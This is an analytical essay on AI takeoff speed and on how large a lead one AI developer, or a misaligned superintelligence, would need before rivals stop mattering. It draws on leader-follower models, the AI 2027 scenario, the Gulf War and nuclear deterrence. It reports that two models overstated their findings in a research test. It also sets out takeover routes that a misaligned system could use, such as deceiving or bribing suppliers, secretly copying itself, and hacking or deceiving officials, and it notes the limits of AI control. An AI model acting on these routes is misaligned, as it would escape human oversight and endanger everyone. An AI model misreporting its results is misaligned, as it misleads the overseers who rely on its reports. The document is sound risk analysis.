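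The historical data cannot settle whether software alone could sustain accelerating progress. They come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain the acceleration at about 50 percent, and a number far from that is hard to justify.

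A compute bottleneck would affect some followers more than others. A competitor with as many chips as the leader could run as many experiments, so it would keep up more easily than if progress depended entirely on having slightly smarter AI. A follower with a tenth of the chips would be severely short of both experiments and AI researchers, which also run on chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems. A company with a tenth of that compute could run about two million.

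### Software, chips and factories

If better software alone can't keep progress accelerating, AI could still speed it up by improving chips and building more of them. Davidson and colleagues compare three kinds of intelligence explosion. The chances in the table ignore human obstacles such as regulation.

| What AI has to improve | Longest delay | Chance that progress would accelerate | Who would control it |
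|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models: months | about 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | Printing large numbers of new chips: many months | about 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building new factories: years | about 90% | All of the above, plus mining, construction and energy companies in many countries |

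A software intelligence explosion would concentrate power because a company could carry it out inside data centers it already uses, without new equipment or anyone's permission, and outsiders might not notice. The company with the best algorithms and a large stock of chips could complete several rounds of improvement before others had time to react. A misaligned system at that company would have the same advantages.

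An intelligence explosion that needs new chips would spread power more widely. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Either could refuse to supply the leader, or could supply its competitors as well. Delays would also help followers, because if the leader has to wait two years for a factory, a competitor six months behind can use that time to finish improving its own software and order chips from the same factory.

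This might not produce more near-peers. A chip supplier can obstruct a misaligned AI system without having a powerful AI of its own, but the system might bribe, deceive or replace its suppliers. The leader might also change, because an explosion that depended on factories would favor countries that can build quickly, which Davidson and colleagues think might include China and Saudi Arabia.

Software research will probably be fully automated first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies have detailed data on how their own staff do it. Power could therefore become concentrated before it spreads out. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold, or roughly three years of AI progress at the recent pace, and then slows down until better chips arrive. A follower a few months behind could be badly outmatched while progress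 is fast, then nearly catch up soon after it slows.

### What automated research looked like in 2026

AI companies had automated much of their work by 2026, but it is far less clear how much faster this made their progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May, up from a few percent in January 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) cites a securities filing saying that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. AI progress had obviously not become 45 times as fast, so the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed.

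A better measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that this share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Suppose those ratings are right, AI does its 26 percent instantly, and the other 74 percent takes as long as before. Research would then be 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger because AI also helps people with the remaining work, but automating a quarter of the work does not by itself produce an intelligence explosion.

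AI could nevertheless complete increasingly substantial tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model carrying out a later stage of another's training from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's view that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, with people making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Anthropic added that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

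Models found it much harder to have original ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

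The test suggests that humans were still doing some of the most important parts of the work, though one test of one kind of invention cannot show how good AI is at research in general. Two frontier models also got very different results, so a company's position on a general index may be a poor guide to how much its AI can help with research.

Google DeepMind's experience also suggests a modest effect. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, the company credited more computing power and organizational investment.

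In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company may have made rapid progress after the October report, or he may have been using a looser standard than its researchers did. The October report is better evidence because it included measurements.

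None of this shows one developer getting further ahead because of its AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all using AI throughout their research, and they also sold many of their models to the public. Their research had begun to speed up at about the same time. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

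Small differences in automation could matter much more when research is almost fully automated than they did in 2026. If unautomated work takes as long as before, a company that has automated 90 percent of its research can work at most 10 times as fast, and one that has automated 95 percent can work at most 20 times as fast. The second company could then work twice as fast as the first until the first automated another 5 percent. At 20 times today's pace, the second company would make more progress in each month of that period than it would in a year and a half at today's pace.

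## What do models with a leader and a follower predict?

A follower that only repeats the leader's path stays the same number of months behind. Real followers also learn from the leader, and they often have fewer chips. Gan's model includes both effects. He built it to study agreements between rival countries, but running it with neither side holding back also shows how the lead changes.

### The leader's path

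The leader's capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. In Gan's model it grows at this rate:

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(x × K)

K is the leader's total computing power, which doubles every six months. The share it spends on improving its models is x, which is one half at full speed. Because of the square root, research only doubles in speed when computing power quadruples. The term 10^F represents AI's contribution to AI research: on the same chips, AI at the top of the scale does research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and Gan chose it so that the leader crosses the scale in 18 months. After t months at full speed, the leader has reached

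F = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

It covers about 1 percent of the scale in the first month and 25 percent in the last. By the end it is moving 28 times as fast as at the start. Better AI accounts for a factor of 10 and extra chips for a factor of 2.8.

The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. Gan reports that the project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, depending on the forecaster. Each forecaster also gives a 10 percent chance that it will take much longer, from more than 3.6 years in one forecast to more than 15.5 years in another.

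### The follower's path

The follower's capability, F_B, grows through its own research and through diffusion:

dF_B/dt = a × 2^(t/12) × 10^(F_B) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term represents the follower's own research, which speeds up with more chips and better AI, as the leader's does. The second term represents diffusion, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month.

Gan set a and δ from two estimates by the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 it wrote that the American lead over China seemed to be about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Gan used a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The follower therefore starts at −0.058, where the leader was six months earlier, and moves at the speed the leader had then. This gives a = 0.0016 and δ = 0.106. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap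 each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

Nobody measured that 81 percent. It follows from the two judgments, and it is sensitive to them. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader stops. A catch-up time of twice the lag gives a u of about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of progress. With a lag of four months and the same 12-month catch-up, the share is 94 percent, and with a lag of eight months it is 58 percent. Both lags are within the AI Futures Project's own range.

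The fitted follower is also remarkably weak at research. With equally good AI on the same date, its research would run at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Because research speed in the model scales with the square root of computing power, that corresponds to having 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. China probably has a larger share than that. Even in the study Anthropic cited, which assumed tighter export controls, China had about 9 percent as much AI computing power as the United States (an 11-fold American advantage).

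More chips would make a big difference. Gan derives the catch-up time for a follower that gets nothing from diffusion:

catch-up time = 12 × log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ]

L is the lag in months, and κ is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's when their AI is equally good. A follower with as much computing power as the leader has a κ of 1. If L is 6 and the leader stops, this follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. With a quarter of the leader's computing power, κ is one half and catching up takes 8 months. With an eleventh, it takes 11.8 months.

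That last result casts doubt on the 81 percent figure, because a follower with an eleventh of the leader's chips and no diffusion would also need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimated for China. The estimate therefore fits two kinds of follower equally well: one that copies nearly everything, and one that copies nothing but has more chips than Gan's fitted value implies. These followers behave very differently when the leader keeps advancing.

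### A race to the top of the scale

Gan's paper does not list the positions in this table. They come from solving his equations with both sides at full speed.

| Months into takeoff | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.098 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.106 | 0.188 | 5.7 months |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.196 | 0.297 | 5.4 months |
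| 18 | 1 | 0.355 | 0.645 | 4.9 months |

The follower's lag behind the leader falls from six months to about five, while the gap in capability grows elevenfold. More than half of the final gap opens in the last three months.

A third measure is catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. It starts at 12 months, and in Gan's full-speed race it never falls below 9.9. When the leader reaches the top of the scale, the follower is only five months behind, but it would need most of a year to catch up if the leader stopped there, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

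Here is where several different followers would stand at the moment the leader reaches 1, again from Gan's equations.

| Follower | Position | Calendar lag | Leader's research speed on equal chips, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the leader's path one month late | 0.75 | 1 month | 1.8 times |
| Repeats it three months late | 0.49 | 3 months | 3.2 times |
| Repeats it six months late | 0.29 | 6 months | 5.1 times |
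| Gan's follower | 0.36 | 4.9 months | 4.4 times |
| The same follower without diffusion | −0.01 | 19 months | 10 times |

A system's position on this scale determines only the factor by which AI speeds up research on a given number of chips, shown in the last column. The model doesn't convert positions into skill at hacking, persuasion or designing weapons, so a position of 0.5 doesn't mean a system is half as dangerous as one at 1. For Gan's leader, the speedup factor is only 14 percent higher than the follower's at the start of takeoff, but more than four times as high at the end.

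The six-month row probably understates China's lag. Correcting public scores for unreleased models put the leading Chinese developers up to 8.5 to 11.5 months behind in early 2026. A follower that repeated the leader's path nine months late would reach only 0.18. Takeoff may also come before these lags can change much. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have a staff of only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

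### Changing the assumptions

Without diffusion, the follower in Gan's model never reaches the Automated Coder before the race ends, and its lag triples. Halving the strength of diffusion, δ, alone puts the follower at about 0.22, with a lag of eight months. So whether the lag shrinks or grows depends on the strength of diffusion, but the capability gap grows either way.

The follower with an eleventh of the chips and no diffusion finishes at 0.06, 14 months behind. It would catch a stopped leader as quickly as Gan's follower would, but it falls much further behind a leader that keeps going, because diffusion, unlike the follower's own research, speeds up when the leader pulls away. The time China would need to catch up after a halt is therefore a poor guide to how far behind it would be in a race.

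Gan's form of diffusion also gives the follower a lot of help late in takeoff. Near the end of the race, the follower gains about 7 percent of the scale per month from the leader, more than five times the leader's total monthly progress at the start. Stolen weights could transfer knowledge that fast, but staff changing jobs or engineers working through a competitor's papers probably could not.

**Computing power.** A follower that repeats the leader's path exactly has only the computing power that the leader had months earlier, which at a six-month lag is half of what the leader has now. But American rivals could have as much computing power as the leader. If a follower matches the leader's computing power on every date and gets nothing from diffusion, then when the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.89 if it started one month behind, 0.75 if it started three months behind, and 0.61 if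 it started six months behind. The lag also shrinks, for example from three months to one, because both sides' stocks of chips keep growing, so the follower redoes the leader's earlier work with more chips than the leader had and finishes it faster.

This may be the most important result about near-peers. Two American companies three months apart with similar chips would finish takeoff much closer together than you would expect from their release dates, although their gap would still grow more than sevenfold.

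**The length of takeoff and the effect of better AI.** The next table shows followers that repeat the leader's path, under different assumptions about the leader. Computing power doubles every six months in every case.

| Takeoff | One month late | Three months late | Six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 18 months | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 36 months | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
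| 18 months, with better AI not speeding up research | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Doubling the length of takeoff helps the follower less than one might expect, because a slow takeoff in this model is slow mainly at the beginning and the last few months are still very fast. Removing the tenfold boost from better AI helps more. Gan assumed that boost rather than estimating it, and research bottlenecks like those Epoch AI and others have proposed would reduce it. If experiments or the time needed to train new models held research back late in takeoff, a follower would finish much closer to the leader than in the main version of the model.

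Where the follower's progress comes from makes little difference, provided the follower was keeping pace at the start and diffusion doesn't stop. A six-month follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research ends at 0.29, and one that initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion ends at 0.36.

The model also leaves out several ways a race could become less even. The follower's computing power grows at the same rate as the leader's, regardless of either side's revenue. Diffusion runs only from leader to follower. Nobody merges, steals a whole model all at once, or attacks anyone else's data centers. Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do.

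### RAND's model of permanent leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND model of two competing economies, examines when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. Its outcome is the income of a leading and a following bloc, not the capability of either side's best AI.

The core of the model is a pair of feedbacks. Leaving out hardware limits and the temporary head start, the technology gap X and the deployment gap Z change as follows:

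dX/dt = p × X + q × Z

dZ/dt = m × X + n × Z

If p is negative, a technology gap tends to close by itself as knowledge spreads. If p is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. The value of n is always negative, because followers gradually adopt AI too. The other two terms connect the gaps. The term q measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and m measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

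The gaps grow without limit if p + n is above zero, or if q × m is greater than p × n. For example, suppose each gap would close at a rate of 20 percent a year without the other. Then p × n is 0.04, and the gaps still widen if q and m are both above 0.2. A leader can therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion, because more use leads to better AI and better AI leads to more use.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with random values. The ranges below cover two assumptions about how quickly investment responds to new technology.

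| Length of the head start | Income gap eventually closes | Leader is 100 times as rich within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more likely but had almost no effect on whether the gap eventually closed. This result is built into the equations, so it is weak evidence that even a three-month lead could be permanent. In a linear system like this one, p, q, m and n determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the size of the initial gap affects only how large it is at any later date. The result could change if the follower responded more strongly to a larger gap or if the leader ran out of improvements to make.

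The gap kept growing in 80 percent of simulations, but that figure also reflects the chosen ranges more than the world. Sytsma drew p from between −0.3 and 0.5, so five in every eight simulations began with an intelligence explosion. He drew q and m from between 0 and 1 because there is no historical evidence on either. In the example above, random values from that range would make the gaps widen 83 percent of the time. A gap that never closes can also be small. In the simulations where the gap kept growing but did not reach a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

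Of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. In nearly all the rest, the leader spent its extra income on more hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more. Those gaps grew more slowly, and followers could still act to prevent them. Once the leader was five times as rich, the strongest package of restrictions on its technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one.

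Sytsma's intelligence explosions are also slow. At his highest value of p, that feedback by itself doubles the technology gap about every 17 months, and simulations with an explosion took around ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income gap. In Gan's race, the capability gap grows elevenfold in 18 months. Sytsma set the upper limit on p by assuming that only the leader automates AI research and that three quarters of the resulting advantage leaks away, whereas Gan assumes that the follower also automates its research a little later.

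The RAND model also assumes that AI does what its owners want. It can indicate when one bloc would become permanently richer than another, but a misaligned system would not need to wait for its country's income to grow a hundredfold. The model's narrower lesson for the first misaligned superintelligence is that a lead is most likely to become permanent if the leader's AI improves itself faster than the improvements spread, and that outsiders then have much less chance of reversing it.

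### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes a similar race. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads its competitors by three to nine months. In early 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, which helps DeepCent, China's leading AI company. DeepCent is only two months behind that fall, when OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is misaligned.

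OpenBrain's AI is by then making progress on algorithms about 50 times as fast as humans could alone, so a two-month gap in this story is worth about eight years of ordinary research. In Gan's model, which has much less acceleration, a follower that repeats the leader's path two months late is at 0.60 when the leader reaches 1.

In both of the scenario's endings, a weaker Chinese AI survives and makes a deal with the American one. Its bargaining power comes at least as much from its position inside China as from its ability. The scenario combines a short lag, an enormous capability gap and a rival that still matters. This combination is coherent, but the authors chose the outcome, so it isn't evidence that such a rival would survive.

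The pace of progress in *AI 2027* has held up better than its authors expected. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI's effect on the speed of research is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

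METR's estimate covers one company, and Google had reported no significant speed-up as recently as October. If Anthropic were moving twice as fast as a competitor behind it, the competitor's lag would grow by half a month every month, not counting any diffusion. That would be an early sign of a leader pulling away. More likely, the companies measured different things and several of them are accelerating.

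### What a pause does to a lead

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model, from November 2026 to January 2027, is a small test of how much lead a developer loses by pausing. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", given how close the American companies are to each other. If all of Anthropic's research had stopped, the company would have lost six weeks to each competitor.

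But only the large training run had to wait. The AI Futures Project, in a reaction to the announcement written by Lifland, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Researchers can presumably keep improving their methods in the meantime, and new chips keep arriving, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. Amodei's description may still be fair commercially, since a competitor could release a better model during those six weeks. Two or three days hardly matter for the size of a lead at superintelligence, though that depends on when they fall. At the very end of takeoff in Gan's model, the leader covers about 3 percent of the scale in three days.

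Short delays add up when they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to test Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using each new model for research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. Each wait slows research only a little because the previous model is nearly as good, but the wait recurs with every new model.

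Gould and Bostock asked whether the rule would add enough time for safety, and concluded that it falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But if Anthropic were three months ahead and no competitor adopted the rule, a 37-day delay would make it lose more than a third of its lead. If every American company adopted it, their order would probably stay the same, but Chinese developers would gain on all of them.

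Gan compares larger restrictions on the leader while the follower keeps racing. The table shows how close the follower gets, measured by the shortest catch-up time at any point before the leader finishes.

| Restriction on the leader | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 months |
| Only 5% of computing power for capability research, with 25% for safety | 4.5 months |
| Research may use only older models | 3.9 months |
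| Monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe | 1.5 months |
| 12-month pause at the start of takeoff | 0 |

The timing of a restriction matters as much as its severity. A limit on monthly risk slows the leader only a little early in takeoff but a lot near the end, when the AI is most dangerous, so the follower gets close while both sides have very capable systems. In Gan's simulations, this raises the overall probability of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent, although the limit makes the leader's own AI safer. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues that slowing down late is best, because extra time is most useful then and stronger AI can help with safety research. Part of this disagreement comes from Gan's assumption that whoever first reaches the top of the scale ends the danger from everyone else. Without that assumption, a catastrophe is almost certain in his simulations with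 or without the limit.

In Gan's model, the leader would stay ahead of the follower indefinitely by putting as little as 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research. It can slow down this much only because the fitted follower is so poor at its own research, and it would lose most of that margin against a rival with more chips.

Slowing down might lengthen a lead. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from the most capable states, so if a company races to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. A company that slowed down to work on security could be further ahead when it reached that level. A slower leader also gives followers less to distill. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so a leader could pause for a year and still restart with some of its lead.

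When both sides pause, chips keep accumulating, so the takeoff that follows is faster. After a two-year pause, the leader in Gan's model would have 16 times as much computing power and could do research four times as fast. It would then cross the whole scale in six and a half months instead of 18. The follower's research would speed up by the same factor, but diffusion would have only about a third as much time to help it, so it would finish further behind than if nobody had paused.

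Cheating during the pause might not give the follower a lasting lead either. Gan considers a follower that secretly resumes research on the first day of a three-year pause while the leader waits the full three years. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI after 12 months, but from then on it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with three years' worth of new chips and still reaches the top of the scale first, less than four months after the pause ends. A follower with more chips might keep its lead, and one that could do serious harm during its two years ahead might not need to finish first.

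## How large must a lead be before rivals stop mattering?

A model of takeoff can estimate how far behind a follower would be, but not whether the follower could still get in the leader's way. A rival AI system, or a state or company that uses one, might be able to:

- match the leader, with a real chance of winning a direct struggle
- obstruct the leader without being able to beat it, for example by exposing its plans, guarding computers it wants to break into, or destroying its data centers
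- do neither, in which case the leader can ignore it.

Most estimates of a decisive lead consider only whether rivals could match the leader. A misaligned superintelligence would need a larger lead, because a rival that would certainly lose a war could still get it shut down by exposing it in time. But a rival can also be too weak to expose it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses "AI control", a set of methods for using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, often by having a weaker model watch a stronger one. Most researchers admit that these methods work only within a limited range of capabilities.

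Nobody knows how large a lead must be before rivals stop mattering. Going by the gaps in Gan's model, a rival one month behind at the end of takeoff might still roughly match the leader, and one three months behind could probably only obstruct it. A rival six months behind would matter mainly through its chips, its weapons or the state behind it. These are rough judgments based on arguments about war, industry and politics, because there are no direct tests.

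### Thirty years, or a few months

The best-known estimate of the lead required comes from Kokotajlo, who based it on the history of war since the Industrial Revolution. He used Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He estimated that the strongest country was several times more than 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of about 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

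For much of earlier history, a 30-year lead was probably not enough. Kokotajlo inferred that the lead required shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up:

required lead = 30 years / speed-up over the industrial era

If progress is 10 times as fast, the required lead is 3 years. At 100 times, it is 0.3 years, or a little under four months. The later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the argument that a leader could keep such a lead, but retains this estimate of its size.

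| Lag | Equivalent at 10 times the industrial pace | Equivalent at 100 times | Speed-up at which it equals 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 360 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years | 120 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 60 times |

Within Kokotajlo's range of speeds, a six-month lead is decisive only near the top, a three-month lead is never quite decisive, and a one-month lead is far too short. In his own takeoff story, however, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in the industrial era, so either he was imagining a faster takeoff by then or he made a mistake.

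The formula is a conjecture supported by very little data. When a reader questioned it, Kokotajlo replied that he had "guesstimated" how far the required lead would shrink, and that he would like to see data showing that the lead had shrunk in step with the pace of invention.

Kokotajlo's estimate is about progress in technology generally, whereas takeoff models are about progress in AI. Research on AI software could go 100 times as fast while shipyards and oil refineries worked at nearly their old pace. His German example also depends on industry, because a 1939 army sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and steel. He compares states with whole economies behind them, so his comparisons apply to rival AI systems only if those systems control factories too.

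### What the Gulf War shows

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with roughly equal numbers destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

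He expects superintelligent researchers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He writes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was in the Gulf War. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's, but one year would give only about half of that advantage. Leads of one, three and six months would equal 10 months, 2.5 years and 5 years of progress at the normal pace.

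The Gulf War does little to support Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. He is thinking of attacks that need few new factories, such as hacking that disables an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) disputes that technology alone won the 1991 Gulf War with so few coalition losses. The US Marines, using tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army did using its newest models. Biddle argues that the coalition's technology was so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes that it could exploit. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions and didn't stop shells. Their forward posts also failed to warn the main force of the attack.

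Biddle tested this with a detailed computer simulation of one battle, in which an American regiment attacked an Iraqi brigade during a sandstorm.

| Version of the battle | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| As it was fought | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but do not dig in properly | about 2 |
| Iraqis do both | almost 50 |
| Iraqis do neither, and the Americans arrive strung out | more than 25 |

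With both mistakes corrected, Iraqi losses also fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. A large lead in technology therefore did not guarantee that an attacker would beat a competent defender with few losses. But correcting only one mistake hardly helped, and Biddle found that the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender could make without losing badly.

A superintelligence would probably have a large advantage over human states in skill as well as technology. Governments and armies make plenty of mistakes, and an AI system much better than people at finding them could exploit many at once. A rival AI one month behind would leave fewer openings. A rival three or six months behind would be more likely to have weaknesses that it could not recognize itself. Biddle's result suggests that one overlooked weakness could matter more than the average gap, but he studied tanks, so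 extending it to AI systems is speculative.

The comparison is also about destroying an army in a desert. Saddam Hussein remained in power afterward, and a takeover requires control that lasts.

### Designs are not weapons

The coalition had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a superintelligence that had just invented better ones would still need somebody to manufacture them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) calls America's present lead of three to seven months over China "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage.

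Building the industry behind the weapons also takes time. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 15 months to 5.5 years for data centers. As with new chips, a follower that is one, three or six months behind and keeps pace can finish its own design during the years it takes to build a factory. The delay helps both rival AI systems and human states. It helps less if the capability gap grows enough in the meantime to make the follower's design obsolete, or if AI makes construction much faster.

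Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody has shown that an AI at some level of capability could defeat everything one level below it. A decisive advantage might instead require a large gap, such as being at level 30 while everyone else is at level 15. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, slow progress in robotics would limit what an AI could achieve, even if it were brilliant at designing weapons.

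The faster the leader climbs, the more levels a given lag represents. If each level takes three months, a follower one month behind is at most one level down, and one six months behind is two levels down. If the leader climbs a level every week, a six-month lag is 26 levels. The objection is therefore strong in a slow takeoff and weak at the end of a fast one.

A lead could also become decisive through wealth, without any new weapons. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a leading country whose economy grows faster and faster until it dwarfs all others, without aggression. One reader of Kokotajlo's *Review* suggested, as an upper limit on the economic strength required, that an AI system controlling more than half of the world's output could probably take over by brute force. In Sytsma's model, a leader 100 times as rich as its rival that invested a tenth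 of its income in hardware would spend ten times the rival's annual income on hardware each year. But getting that rich took about a decade on average, even with an intelligence explosion, so other states would have years to respond.

The physical objections are much weaker if the leader can act through what already exists. Breaking into computers, deceiving officials and taking over existing weapons don't require new factories. A misaligned system with a lead of only a few months would have good reason to choose these methods, and rival AI systems would be most useful in guarding against them.

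### A weaker rival with more chips

In Gan's model, research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so a follower needs many extra chips to make up for a worse AI. The table shows, for each lag, how much more computing power than the leader a follower would need to do research as fast when the leader reaches the top of the scale, if the follower has been retracing the leader's path.

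| Lag | Leader's research speed with equal chips | Computing power the follower would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8 times the follower's | 3 times the leader's |
| 3 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 6 months | 5.1 times | 26 times |

Several American companies that pooled their chips, or a government that took over their data centers, might have three times as much computing power as the leader. Ten times is much harder to imagine, and 26 times would be possible only if the leader had a very small share of the world's chips. So a coalition one month behind might match the leader's research, but one six months behind could not. These figures apply only to research. Extra chips might make up for a lag more effectively in defensive work that many copies of a model can do in parallel, such as checking millions of lines of software for flaws.

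States can obstruct a leading AI project without using AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that fears domination to consider sabotage or missile strikes on data centers, and missiles would work equally well whether the state's AI was one month or six months behind. Such attacks could stop work at a site almost immediately, but the state would have to know which site to hit, and an AI system that had secretly copied itself elsewhere would survive. The missiles would be much more useful if a near-peer could detect the plot early.

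### Do nuclear weapons protect the loser?

Dominating the world would require some way of dealing with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a couple of years would be enough even for this. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are much more skeptical. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, they argued that even a rival with a massive lead in AI cannot fully impose its will on a country that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. To remove that threat, an attacker would have to destroy all the country's nuclear weapons, disable the systems that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever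 was launched.

Each option is extremely difficult. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. Even a country far behind in AI could make its land-based launchers harder to locate with cheap countermeasures such as netting over roads, decoys and faster vehicles. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of 1,000 warheads would still leave 50. The attacker also could not test the strike in advance, so it would have to risk its survival on a prediction that the strike would work.

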